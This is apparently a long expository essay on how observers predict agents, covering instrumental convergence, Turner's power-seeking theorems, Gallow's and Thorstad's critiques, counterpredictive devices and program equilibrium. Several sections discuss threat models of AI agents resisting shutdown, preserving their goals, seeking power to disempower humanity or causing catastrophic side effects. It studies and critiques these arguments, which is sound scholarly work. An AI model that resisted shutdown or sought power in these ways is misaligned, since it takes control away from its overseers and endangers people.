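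Goal-directedness isn't necessarily an illusion, even if an agent seems goal-directed only to observers who lack detailed knowledge of it. Similarly, we could in principle predict that a helium balloon will rise by tracking every molecule around it, but that doesn't make density an illusion. Density is useful because we can't track the molecules in practice.

Few real cases are as clear as the case of Bob and Alice. If Bob moved the cheese while Alice was out, he should expect her to look in the old place first, however clever she is. Better reasoning doesn't give her evidence that only he has seen, so he still needs to keep track of her beliefs.

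*Relative Abstracted Agency*, a post by Audere, arranges methods of predicting an agent's behaviour on a scale, from relying only on the agent's goal to simulating the agent in full.

| Strategy | What the observer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Terminalizing | Asks which outcomes the agent would most like | An amateur predicts the result when Magnus Carlsen plays |
| Projecting | Asks what she would do with the agent's goals and resources | A good player faces an engine that she has a small chance of beating |
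| Psychologizing | Also allows for the agent's particular strengths and flaws | Kasparov gives up material to steer Deep Blue towards positions where he thinks it is weak |
| Mechanizing | Treats the agent as a mechanism and studies its regularities | A person predicts a jellyfish |
| Simulating | Runs a faithful copy of the agent | An idealised predictor with unlimited computing power |

The post claims that an observer usually does best near the top of the table with agents far more capable than she is, and near the bottom with agents she can easily outthink. It also proposes a measure, TERM/SIM, for an observer who can get a truthful answer to one yes-or-no question. TERM is the value to her of the best question about the agent's utility function, and SIM is the value of the best question about its physical state. The ratio should be below 1 for a rock and above 1 for a superintelligence.

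One critic complained that the post ignored earlier work, especially Dennett's. This is fair, since Dennett's design stance is close to mechanizing and his intentional stance covers much of the upper part of the table. Another critic asked how to separate questions about an agent's utility function from questions about its physical state. This is a serious problem for the ratio, because if a program stores its utility function in memory, any question about the function is also a question about its physical state. SIM can then never be smaller than TERM, so the ratio can never exceed 1.

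The ratio also depends on what the observer already knows. A passenger who is certain of his driver's destination gains nothing from another answer about her goals, so for him TERM is zero. By this measure she is less of an agent than a driver whose destination he doesn't know, even though he bases his entire forecast on her goal. The scale is better for describing an observer's choices than for measuring agency.

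### Where outcome forecasts go wrong

A forecast based on the wrong goal gets worse as the agent becomes more capable. If somebody has secretly paid Kasparov to lose, his skill helps him lose convincingly. If the caretaker wants to stay in the building and needs an excuse, he will deliberately try a locked door, and he will get out only if all ten doors are unlocked. The observer who was 99.9% sure he would escape will then be wrong 99.9% of the time. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that he wants to stay, she can't be more than about 95% sure that he will leave, no matter how many doors there are.

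A capable agent with a known goal may also be unable to influence the result. A brilliant mathematician can't win a fair lottery more often than anyone else with the same number of tickets. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes problems in which one solution works and all the others are equally useless. Opening a safe with a million combinations is such a problem if wrong guesses give no hint of the right one. A more intelligent agent won't open it faster unless it can find a way round the lock.

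Other agents can also limit an agent's control over the outcome. When two highly competent, equally strong players both want to win, an observer can't tell from their goals who will win. Greater ability can make up for a worse starting position, but only up to a point. Arbital suggests that a superhuman Go program might beat the best human player even after giving them a two-stone advantage. The program would lose with a large enough handicap, but an observer who has never seen it play with one will find it hard to say how large.

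Even a correct forecast of success leaves out most of what will happen. About half of the caretaker's ten doors are unlocked on a typical day, and they may open onto different streets. Somebody waiting outside one of these doors would usually miss him.

Side effects are a more serious omission. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, where people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives every living person several tumours, because that is the fastest way to test its drugs. An observer who predicted that it would find a cure would have been right, but would have missed the most important outcome, which was that everyone was given tumours.

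An agent that doesn't care about a side effect may still make it more likely. Suppose 20% of the building's doors have an alarm, and the caretaker doesn't mind setting one off. If the alarms have nothing to do with the locks, the chance that he does is 20%. But people may be less careful to lock a door that has an alarm. Say 90% of the doors with alarms are unlocked, and 40% of the others. Half of all doors are still unlocked, so his chance of escape is unchanged. But he chooses among the unlocked doors, and 36% of those have alarms, so the chance that he sets one off rises to about 36%. To predict a side effect, an observer therefore needs to know whether the actions that cause it also tend to achieve the agent's goal.

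### Whether intelligence explains anything

"Kasparov will win because he is a better player" may sound like an empty explanation. *The Futility of Intelligence*, a post by XiXiDu, makes this objection to many claims about artificial intelligence. It tests them by replacing the word "intelligence" with "magic". A prediction that a machine will use its superior intelligence to get control of physical equipment tells us just as much about how that will happen if we write "superior magic" instead.

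A commenter replied that attributing a win to intelligence, like attributing one to speed, rules out other explanations, even if it isn't the deepest explanation available. If a cheetah wins a race because it is fast, it didn't win because it had a head start or because the others weren't trying. In the same way, if General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent, he didn't win them through luck, superior numbers or better weapons.

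The reply seems right about results. But to predict with such a statement, the observer has to judge the agent's ability before she sees the result. She can do this with Kasparov because his rating comes from earlier games. If her only evidence that a general is brilliant is the battle he has just won, then "he won because he is brilliant" could not have helped her predict its outcome.

The objection is stronger against claims about how an agent will achieve its goal. Someone who says that a machine will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology is predicting a particular action. Knowing that the machine is intelligent doesn't justify that prediction. Anyone who accepts Vinge's principle should distrust it unless there is separate evidence that nanotechnology would be the machine's best option.

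Another commenter asked how we can distinguish skill from luck. An ordinary general would win four evenly matched battles in a row one time in 16 by luck alone. Suppose a brilliant general always wins, and an observer sees a general win all four. If she initially thought he was equally likely to be brilliant or ordinary, she should now be about 94% sure he is brilliant. But if only one general in a hundred is brilliant, she should be only about 14% sure. The commenter compared this to investment companies that start many funds, quietly close the ones that do badly and advertise the survivors.

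The same commenter doubted that skill in one field carries over to another, such as from chess to war. The defender of general intelligence answered that people are better than dogs at both, although people did not evolve a separate ability for either. Both points can be true, because a large difference in general ability probably shows up almost everywhere, while a small one may matter less than experience. When the difference is small, the observer needs evidence of the agent's ability in the domain in question.

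### When the observer knows little about the goal

An observer may be able to tell that an agent is pursuing a goal without knowing what the goal is. Arbital gives the example of people finding a huge alien machine. If it has superconducting cables, they can guess that the cables carry electrical power efficiently from one place to another without knowing what the power is for, because many different projects need power.

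Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 applied this idea to intelligent agents. Their claim, known as instrumental convergence, is that an agent with almost any final goal is likely to try to stay in existence, keep its goals unchanged, improve its own abilities and acquire resources. If they are right, an observer can predict some of an agent's intermediate steps even when she can't predict the final outcome.

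Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that Bostrom's statement of the idea contains two claims, that such things would be useful to most agents that had them and that most agents will pursue them. The second does not follow from the first, because an agent also has to consider what it would have to give up and the risk of failure. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take.

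Thorstad draws the same distinction and identifies a third, much stronger claim, that agents will pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only this claim would support the conclusion that capable agents are likely to cause a catastrophe. An agent can want something without doing everything it could to get it. Thorstad says, for example, that he would like more money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too.

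#### What Turner and colleagues proved

Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much it cares about later rewards. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals:

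$$\mathrm{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

$V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state $s$ if its reward function is $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for $s$ because power concerns what the agent can still bring about. It then averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

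Turner and colleagues then compared states that offer different numbers of options. Suppose that, after we relabel some states, every possible future from state B is also a possible future from state A. They proved that if we shuffle any set of rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles give A more power than B as give B more power than A. They proved a similar result for actions. If one action leads to a region with more options than a second action does, the first is optimal in at least as many shuffles as the second, provided that no third action leads to either region.

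Suppose an agent cares only about which final state it ends up in. It can shut down, which is one final state, or carry on and then choose between two others. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. Shutting down is best in two of them, and carrying on is best in the other four. If carrying on led to nine final states instead of two, it would be best in 90% of the possible assignments.

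The condition about a third action usually fails if the agent can undo a step, because the agent can then go back and reach the same states another way. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents which care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

#### Gallow's random desires

Gallow uses probabilities instead of shuffles. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He assumes that, as far as we know, every complete way the world could turn out is equally likely to satisfy her, and that learning how much she likes one gives us no information about how much she likes another. He then asks what Sia would do if she were perfectly rational.

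In a one-off choice between two actions, such as whether to let somebody switch her off, we should think Sia equally likely to choose either. With three or more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. An action that is certain to lead to one outcome may have a very high or very low value to Sia. If an action could lead to several outcomes, its value is an average, and averages are less often extreme. The predictable action is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's illustration, the probabilities of Sia choosing each of three actions are about 38%, 33% and 29%, so the effect isn't large.

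Gallow finds two other biases. Sia tends to preserve her desires, as Bostrom claimed, and she tends to make choices that give her more choices later, which agrees with Turner and colleagues. For example, suppose Sia can either shut down or carry on and then choose between two things. She has three plans, two of which begin with carrying on, so if the outcome of each plan is certain, she carries on with probability 2/3.

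But carrying on usually leaves more to chance, and the two biases then oppose each other. In this example, if our uncertainty about her desires follows a normal distribution, the probability that she carries on falls from 2/3 towards 1/2 as the results of carrying on become less predictable. Replying to critics, Gallow said he didn't know which bias would be stronger in a particular realistic decision.

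He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. Sia may even leave more to chance by improving her own mind, since she can't be sure what she will choose afterwards. He also gives examples in which a known goal conflicts with the supposedly convergent steps. If Sia wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay her.

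Gallow's assumption that desires for different worlds are independent is hard to accept. Somebody who would love a world with a million paperclips would presumably also like one with a million and one. If an agent values similar worlds similarly, resources that help it reach one of them may help it reach many. When critics questioned his probabilities, Gallow asked which ones they would use instead to make sense of claims about unknown desires. This is a good challenge to anyone who says that "most" goals favour power, but it doesn't show that his probabilities describe any agent that people are likely to build.

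#### Thorstad's objections and some replies

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues did not prove that agents will seek to disempower humanity. Their definition of power measures how well an agent can achieve its own goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save whales gains power in this sense by putting itself in a better position to save whales, which need not take power from people. He adds that their results about shutdown mainly support the claim that an agent already seeking to disempower humanity would resist being switched off.

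He also shows that the results depend on how we count states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. In the simple case above, with five states in Dreamland and two outside, Dreamland would be the best choice in five shuffles out of seven. If agents would prefer Dreamland, designers could make them safe by telling them about it. It is far more plausible that agents would see counting sheep as much the same as being switched off, in which case counting states is not a reliable guide to what they will do. The exponential choice rule has a similar weakness, since counting two pavements as separate options changed the walker's predicted route.

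Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on its actual rewards, not on shuffled ones. If we know it values shutdown most, it doesn't matter that most shuffles of its values would favour carrying on. The shuffles help an observer only if she has reason to think the agent was about equally likely to end up with any of them. Training makes this doubtful, because developers reward some kinds of behaviour and not others.

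He also doubts that training will produce agents with dangerously wrong goals. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving people tumours. This is weak evidence because it shows that the model can recognise the morally acceptable answer, not what an agent will do when it has the means to act.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends instrumental convergence. It agrees that earlier theorems assumed too much about agents' goals, in particular that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards over time. It uses a more general framework to define three strengths of instrumental convergence and gives several definitions of power. It argues that power is a convergent goal under each definition, though to different degrees.

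Other philosophers have questioned individual steps in the argument. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler) argues that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin) argues that the case for convergence needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support its conclusions about danger.

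Much of this dispute is about agents whose goals are completely unknown, but an observer usually knows something about an agent's goals. If she knows that an agent wants one of several things that all cost a lot of money, she can predict that it will probably try to raise money, without needing a theorem about every possible goal. To predict how far it will go to get the money, she would have to find out what else it cares about.

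## Agents that react to predictions about them

An observer who correctly works out that an agent will try to raise money may still be wrong if the agent hears her prediction and changes its plans. In the cases so far, the prediction didn't affect the agent. The friend driving to the airport didn't know which way her passenger expected her to turn. If he had said "you'll go left here", she might have gone right to tease him, although she would probably still have got him to his flight.

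### A machine that does the opposite

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a green light and a red light. When somebody feeds the box a prediction of which light will flash, it flashes the other one, so no prediction fed to it can be right. Ismael calls this a counterpredictive device. It involves no chance and would be easy to build. Lloyd's decider, which asks a predictor what its own answer will be and then gives the other answer, works in the same way.

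An observer can still predict which light the box will flash, provided the box doesn't receive that prediction. She could type in "green" and write the correct prediction, "red", on a piece of paper in her pocket. A bystander who sees what she types can also tell which light will flash. But the observer can't give the box a correct prediction, however much she knows about its wiring or how fast she can calculate.

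### Secret predictions

Keeping a prediction secret may not be enough if the agent can work it out for itself. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls an agent contrapredictive if it cares more about escaping prediction than about which option it ends up with. Let $\bar{u}_i$ be the value of option $i$ to the agent if somebody has predicted it, and let $u$ be the extra value of choosing an option that nobody predicted. The condition is

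$$u > \max_i \bar{u}_i - \min_i \bar{u}_i.$$

Suppose a general can cross the mountains by a northern pass, worth 10 to him, or a southern pass, worth 7, and taking the pass the enemy doesn't expect adds 5. He will always take the unexpected pass, since even the southern one is worth 12 when the enemy expects him in the north. If surprise adds only 2, he will go north whatever the enemy expects, so they can tell him they expect him there without changing his choice.

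Scriven then assumes that the general knows what information the enemy has about him and has time to draw every conclusion from it. If that information implied that he would go north, he would discover this and go south. Correct information therefore can't imply either choice, so the enemy has no prediction to keep secret. Scriven thinks this is compatible with determinism, because somebody could still explain the choice afterwards. But he concludes that psychologists will never know enough to predict everything that other psychologists do.

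This argument may not apply to an enemy who has information the general doesn't know about, for example from breaking his code. Scriven advises the enemy to save such information for when a great deal is at stake, because acting on it may reveal that they have it.

Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the argument tacitly assumes both the enemy and the general can finish their calculations. If the enemy can't finish, their failure to predict the general shows only that they needed a better computer. The general has to finish too, in order to find out what they predicted. But how much calculation each side needs depends on how much the other does, because the enemy can predict the general only by working through his attempt to copy their own calculation.

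Suppose each side finishes only if it can carry out more steps than the other. If the general can manage two million steps and the enemy one million, he finishes and they have to guess. If the enemy can manage three million, they finish and he never learns what they predicted. The two sides can never both finish. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think real cases are different, and they count the strange conclusion that follows from the premise as a reason to reject the premise.

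They think the hidden premise seems plausible because it is ambiguous. For any general, some enemy could do enough calculation to predict him, and for any enemy, some general could do enough to escape prediction. It doesn't follow that a general and an enemy could both do enough against each other. Giving the general unlimited time wouldn't fix the argument, because the enemy could have unlimited time too, and unless the hidden premise is true, both would calculate forever.

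This reply seems right about secret predictions. If an observer fails to predict such an agent in secret, it is because the agent can out-calculate her, and a sufficiently powerful observer would succeed. But the reply doesn't help an observer who has to announce her prediction. Ismael's box doesn't calculate anything about the observer, so calculating faster wouldn't help her.

### Determinism and the observer's own prediction

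In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle, and could therefore predict the entire future of a deterministic universe. Such an intelligence ought to know which light the box will flash, but if it had to tell the box its prediction, the prediction would be wrong.

Ismael's solution has two parts. First, determinism doesn't imply that anyone inside the universe could have the knowledge Laplace imagined. Only the complete state of the universe fixes the future. No matter how many past events an observer has recorded, she can't infer from them that nothing else exists, and one more object could change what happens next. In relativity, even a perfect record of everything that could have affected her by today leaves out influences that will arrive tomorrow from further away.

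Second, the observer's prediction helps cause what she is trying to predict. To work out which light will flash, she needs to know what she will type, but what she types depends on the result of the calculation she is still doing. If she concludes that she will type "green", she should expect a red flash and type "red" instead, which changes the answer again.

The second part seems to matter more here. Nothing arriving from a distant star is likely to affect which light comes on, and an observer with a complete description of the box and its surroundings would face the same difficulty. For a similar reason, Ismael rejects Lloyd's attempt to explain our sense of freedom using the halting problem. Someone who simulated her own decision before making it could look at the result and decide otherwise, even with a solution to the halting problem.

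Some announcements can't be wrong. If a computer is asked what word it will display in reply to that same question, any word it displays will be correct. Ismael compares decisions to such answers. A driver deciding which way to turn doesn't need evidence about what she will decide, but her passenger does.

### Announcements that allow for their own effect

Many agents react to a forecast without trying to defeat it, and an observer may then be able to announce one that comes true. Scriven discusses a result of Herbert Simon's about published election forecasts. Suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but her supporters become complacent when they expect her to do well. If the forecast is $x$ per cent, she gets $65 - 0.25x$ per cent. A pollster who publishes 55% will be wrong, because she will get about 51%. If he publishes 52%, she will get exactly 52%.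 This forecast is a fixed point, which means it is still correct after people have reacted to it.

A fixed point exists whenever the vote changes smoothly with the forecast, but Scriven objects that the vote may jump. Some voters may want to show support for a candidate but not want her to win, and will stop voting for her once the forecast puts her above 50%. If she gets 48% when the forecast puts her above 50%, and 52% otherwise, every forecast is wrong.

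Announcing a probability instead of a definite prediction has the same problem. If the box flashes red whenever the announced probability of green is at least 50%, and green otherwise, then the true probability of green is always 0% or 100% and never the one announced. If the box instead became gradually less likely to flash green as the announced probability rose, there would be a fixed point, a probability that an observer could announce and that would still be true once announced.

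### Rational players with unknown tastes

Agents can make predictions about them fail without meaning to. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young study players who want only to win but must also predict one another.

In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Beth each turn a coin to heads or tails at the same moment. If the coins match, Beth pays Ann a dollar, and otherwise Ann pays Beth a dollar. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only her own. This game has exactly one, in which each player chooses heads with probability 1/2. Neither player can then foresee the other's next move, but each can correctly predict its probability, which is all that Foster and Young require.

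They then replace the dollar with four different prizes. The players' tastes never change, but neither player knows how much the other likes each prize or minds paying for it.

| | Beth plays heads | Beth plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays heads** | Beth buys Ann an ice cream | Ann buys Beth a cola |
| **Ann plays tails** | Ann buys Beth some crisps | Beth buys Ann a milkshake |

Suppose Ann and Beth play once a day and care only about today's prize. For ten days Beth has alternated between tails and heads, ending with heads. Ann expects tails next, so she will play tails to match it. But if Beth is good at predicting Ann, she will foresee this and play heads, making Ann's forecast wrong. If Ann foresees that and switches to heads, Beth will want to play tails. Whatever Ann and Beth confidently predict about each other, at least one of them will be wrong.

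Both can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random and the other knows roughly with what probability. But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only if her options are exactly equally good. Suppose Beth values buying the ice cream at −1, the cola at 2, the crisps at 1 and the milkshake at −3. If she thinks Ann will play heads with probability $p$, then heads is worth $1 - 2p$ to her and tails is worth $5p - 3$. These are equal only when $p$ is 4/7, which is about 0.571. If her forecast is 0.57, she will certainly play heads, and if it is 0.58, she will certainly play tails.

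Beth's forecast is very unlikely to be exactly 4/7. Ann can't see Beth's tastes, so they affect Ann's behaviour, and any sensible forecast of it, only through Beth's past moves. Beth's method gives one forecast for each possible history of ten days, and there are finitely many such histories. Her tastes, however, could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the probability that they produce an exact tie with any of these forecasts is zero. The same is true on every other day, so on each day at least one player is predicting badly.

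### What Foster and Young proved

Players who think ahead might do better, because they could try out moves to see how the other responds, or settle into a pattern. Foster and Young's theorem also applies to them.

The starting point is a two-player game with finitely many actions, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Every Nash equilibrium of the game gives every action some chance of being played. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a random amount between $-\lambda/2$ and $\lambda/2$, drawn independently from a continuous distribution. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only her own payoffs. They then repeat the game forever, and each observes all of the other's actions.

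A player learns to predict if her average squared error shrinks to zero:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lvert p_t - q_t \rvert^2 = 0,$$

where $p_t$ is her forecast of the probabilities with which the other will act in round $t$, and $q_t$ is the true set of probabilities. This allows bad forecasts as long as they become rare.

Suppose that both players are perfectly rational, that each values later rounds less than earlier ones by any amount, and that each revises her forecasts using only the actions she has observed. The theorem is that if $\lambda$ is small enough, then for all payoffs except a set of probability zero, with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other and play never comes close to a Nash equilibrium. This holds for any initial beliefs and any such method of learning, even if each player correctly takes into account everything the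 other's moves have revealed about the other's payoffs.

The proof assumes that both players learn to predict each other. There must then be a long run of rounds in which both forecast well. Neither can expect to gain much during this run, because one player's gain is nearly equal to the other's loss and each could protect herself by choosing each action with equal probability. If one player almost never chose some action, the other would foresee this and profit from it. So both must choose at random for many rounds in a row, which requires their actions to tie in expected payoff. When players think ahead, a tie depends on later payoffs as well as the immediate one, but Foster and Young show that it still requires payoffs that have probability zero.

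In practice, each time a player acts on a forecast of her opponent's behaviour, the opponent sees the action and revises her own plans, so the forecast goes out of date.

More computing power would not help, since the theorem holds even if the players can calculate and remember without limit. Each player lacks information about the other's payoffs. If both knew all the payoffs, they could work out the equilibrium, as in the game for a dollar. An outsider who knew both players' payoffs and how they form their forecasts could predict what each will do, as long as she didn't tell them her prediction.

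An outsider without this information may still be able to predict averages. Suppose each player assumes that the other will play heads as often as in past rounds, and chooses the best reply. In games like matching pennies, the long-run share of heads then approaches its Nash equilibrium value, although the players keep mispredicting each other's next move.

The theorem depends heavily on perfect rationality. With a forecast of 0.57, Beth's two options differ in value by only 0.01, yet she must play heads with certainty. Under the exponential choice rule with $\beta = 1$, she would play heads about 50.2% of the time, and Ann could be nearly right by predicting an even chance. The proof does not apply to players who choose this way, so slightly erratic players may be able to learn to predict each other even in cases where perfectly rational players can't.

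Whether prediction fails also depends on the kind of game. Two drivers who only want to avoid a collision can settle on keeping left, and each is then happy for the other to predict that. Foster and Young extend their result to any finite game if the random changes to its payoffs follow a normal distribution, because these changes could turn it into a game like matching pennies. But in this extension they show only that prediction fails with positive probability, which may be very small.

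### Beliefs with a grain of truth

Eight years earlier, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) had reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. They also study rational players who repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs and start with beliefs about one another's strategies. If each player's beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using (a "grain of truth"), all the players eventually predict the course of play accurately, and therefore play approximately according to a Nash equilibrium.

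A small initial probability is enough because evidence multiplies it. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Beth always alternates, and otherwise expects her to toss a coin. Each day Beth alternates doubles the odds that she always does. After ten days Ann thinks this about 51% likely, and after twenty days 99.9% likely. If she had given it a probability of zero, no amount of evidence would have raised it.

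But Beth is also a rational learner, so her strategy is a best reply to her own changing beliefs about Ann. Foster and Young describe an argument by John Nachbar that the beliefs that seem natural tend to rule out such strategies. Suppose each player believes that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and tries to learn it. The expected payoffs from heads and tails are almost never exactly equal, so each player will play heads for certain on some days and tails for certain on others, which the other player had not considered possible.

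In games like matching pennies with unknown prizes, Foster and Young's theorem implies that at least one player's beliefs almost always lack a grain of truth, meaning that they give zero probability to the other player's actual strategy. Otherwise, both players would learn to predict each other. A player who thinks the other's payoffs could lie anywhere in a continuous range gives each exact value zero probability, and may therefore give zero probability to the strategy that follows from it.

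We could try to avoid this by giving the players a longer list of strategies to consider. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma to show why this can backfire. In each round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round $t$ or until the other defects, then defect for ever", including the one that never defects first. Whatever a player believes about which of these the other will use, the best reply is also on the list, so both players have a grain of truth. If we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best reply may be a more complicated strategy that isn't on the list.

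Listing every strategy that a computer program could follow doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that considers all the programs usually has to be more powerful than any of them, so it isn't on its own list. If its opponent is the same kind of agent, neither can consider the other possible.

### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solve this with reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that program $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ greater than $p$?", where $T$ may itself consult the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability of a 1 is greater than $p$, and no if the probability of a 0 is greater than $1-p$. In any other case, such as when the probability of a 1 is exactly $p$, it may give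 either answer or choose at random.

Allowing the oracle to choose its answer at random prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were less than 1/2, the program would probably output 1, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time, making $q$ equal to 1. If $q$ were more than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, making $q$ equal to 0. The only consistent value is 1/2, because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time and the rules allow the oracle to give either answer.

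The program still does the opposite of every answer it receives, just as Ismael's box does. But it can't exploit the oracle, because it gets only the result of a coin toss. Random choice is also why a reflective oracle can't be used to solve the halting problem, as the oracle may answer arbitrarily about a program that never produces an output.

An agent with access to the oracle can use it to choose its actions. If one action is worth 0.7 and another 0.4, the agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability $(0.7 - 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65$ and asks the oracle whether that probability is more than 1/2. The answer is yes, so the agent takes the first action. If the actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, which does the agent no harm. Rational players in matching pennies need exact ties like this so that they can randomize.

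Leike and colleagues let each agent consider every policy that a program with access to the oracle could follow. They prove that an agent that holds beliefs about all these policies and makes the best reply to them is itself such a program. Two such agents therefore each assign a positive probability to the other's policy. If they know the game they are playing, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies that they will learn to predict each other, although neither is more powerful than the other.

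This is consistent with Foster and Young's result, because Leike and colleagues consider only games whose payoffs a program can compute. A number drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being computable, so these games are among the exceptions that "almost all" allows. Neither assumption describes real players exactly, since nobody's tastes are precise to infinitely many decimal places.

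Equally powerful agents could in principle predict each other using a reflective oracle, but no computer can implement one. A program can compute better and better approximations to the oracle, but it cannot determine how close they are. Two ordinary programs that each simulate the other before moving will never finish.

Even with the oracle, agents that don't know which game they are playing may get stuck in suboptimal routines. Leike and colleagues imagine two of them playing matching pennies. The first, which wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails. The second always plays heads, so it wins only a third of the time, although it could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. It doesn't try this because its initial beliefs make it almost certain that any change would end all its future rewards, and the first agent has similar beliefs about its own routine. Each can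 accurately predict what it sees but never learns what would happen if it acted differently.

Agents can avoid this trap by using Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to how likely it seems and acting for a while as if it were true. This makes them explore enough that, in any computable game, each is eventually almost certain to be playing close to a best reply. They generally still don't learn how the others would have responded in situations that never arose.

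*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that agents using Thompson sampling can also have a grain of truth about one another when they don't know the game. It uses the same methods to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. An agent that tries to predict itself therefore need not keep revising its prediction, as the observer in front of Ismael's box does.

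## Proving facts about a program without running it

Ordinary programs can't consult a reflective oracle, but they can predict each other in other ways if each can read the other's source code. A program can run its opponent's code, which is prediction by simulation, or prove a fact about what that code will do, which is a form of prediction by understanding. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is simple enough to allow an exact comparison of the two methods.

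### A game between programs

Ann and Beth each write a program. The programs receive each other's source code, and each then either cooperates or defects. They play only once. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses the following payoffs, with Ann's first:

| | Beth's program cooperates | Beth's program defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's program cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
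| **Ann's program defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ann and Beth chose their actions directly, both would do best to defect, and each would get 1 instead of 2. But a program can base its action on the other program's code, so Ann may change what Beth's program does by submitting a different program. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) points out that this allows credible commitments, which are impossible in the ordinary game. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

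The simplest program that achieves cooperation is CliqueBot, which several researchers invented independently from the 1980s onwards. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If Ann and Beth both submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If Beth submits anything else, Ann's program defects and Beth gets at most 1, so the pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium.

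CliqueBot is very fragile, however. If Beth adds a comment to her copy, the two programs will defect against each other. Comparing code can also mislead a program about what its opponent will do. In episode 49 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Caspar Oesterheld describes an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponent's code. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words but defected anyway. Researchers have since looked for more robust programs, which respond to how an opponent behaves rather than how its code is written. Oesterheld acknowledges that robustness has no agreed formal definition. For example, it is unclear how harshly a program should treat an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time.

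### A simulation that stops

A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy what it does. This works against a program that always cooperates or always defects. But two such programs would simulate each other forever.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this by adding a small probability $\varepsilon$ of cooperating without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, the program simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the result. When two copies play, each simulated program also has a probability $\varepsilon$ of stopping the chain. The number $N$ of nested simulations therefore follows a geometric distribution:

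$$P(N=n) = (1-\varepsilon)^n\,\varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[N] = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, a game needs 19 simulations on average, and about 1% of games need at least 90. The innermost program cooperates without simulating anything. The program that simulated it copies that move, and so does every other program in the chain, so the two players always cooperate.

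We can check that this is an equilibrium. If Beth's program cooperates with probability $q$, Ann's cooperates with probability $0.05 + 0.95q$. Beth's expected payoff is then

$$1 + 2(0.05 + 0.95q) - q = 1.1 + 0.9q,$$

which is highest when her program always cooperates. If it always defects, she gets 1.1, slightly more than the 1 she would get if Ann's program always defected too. Ann can reduce this loss by choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$, but the simulations then take longer. At 0.01, two copies would need 99 on average.

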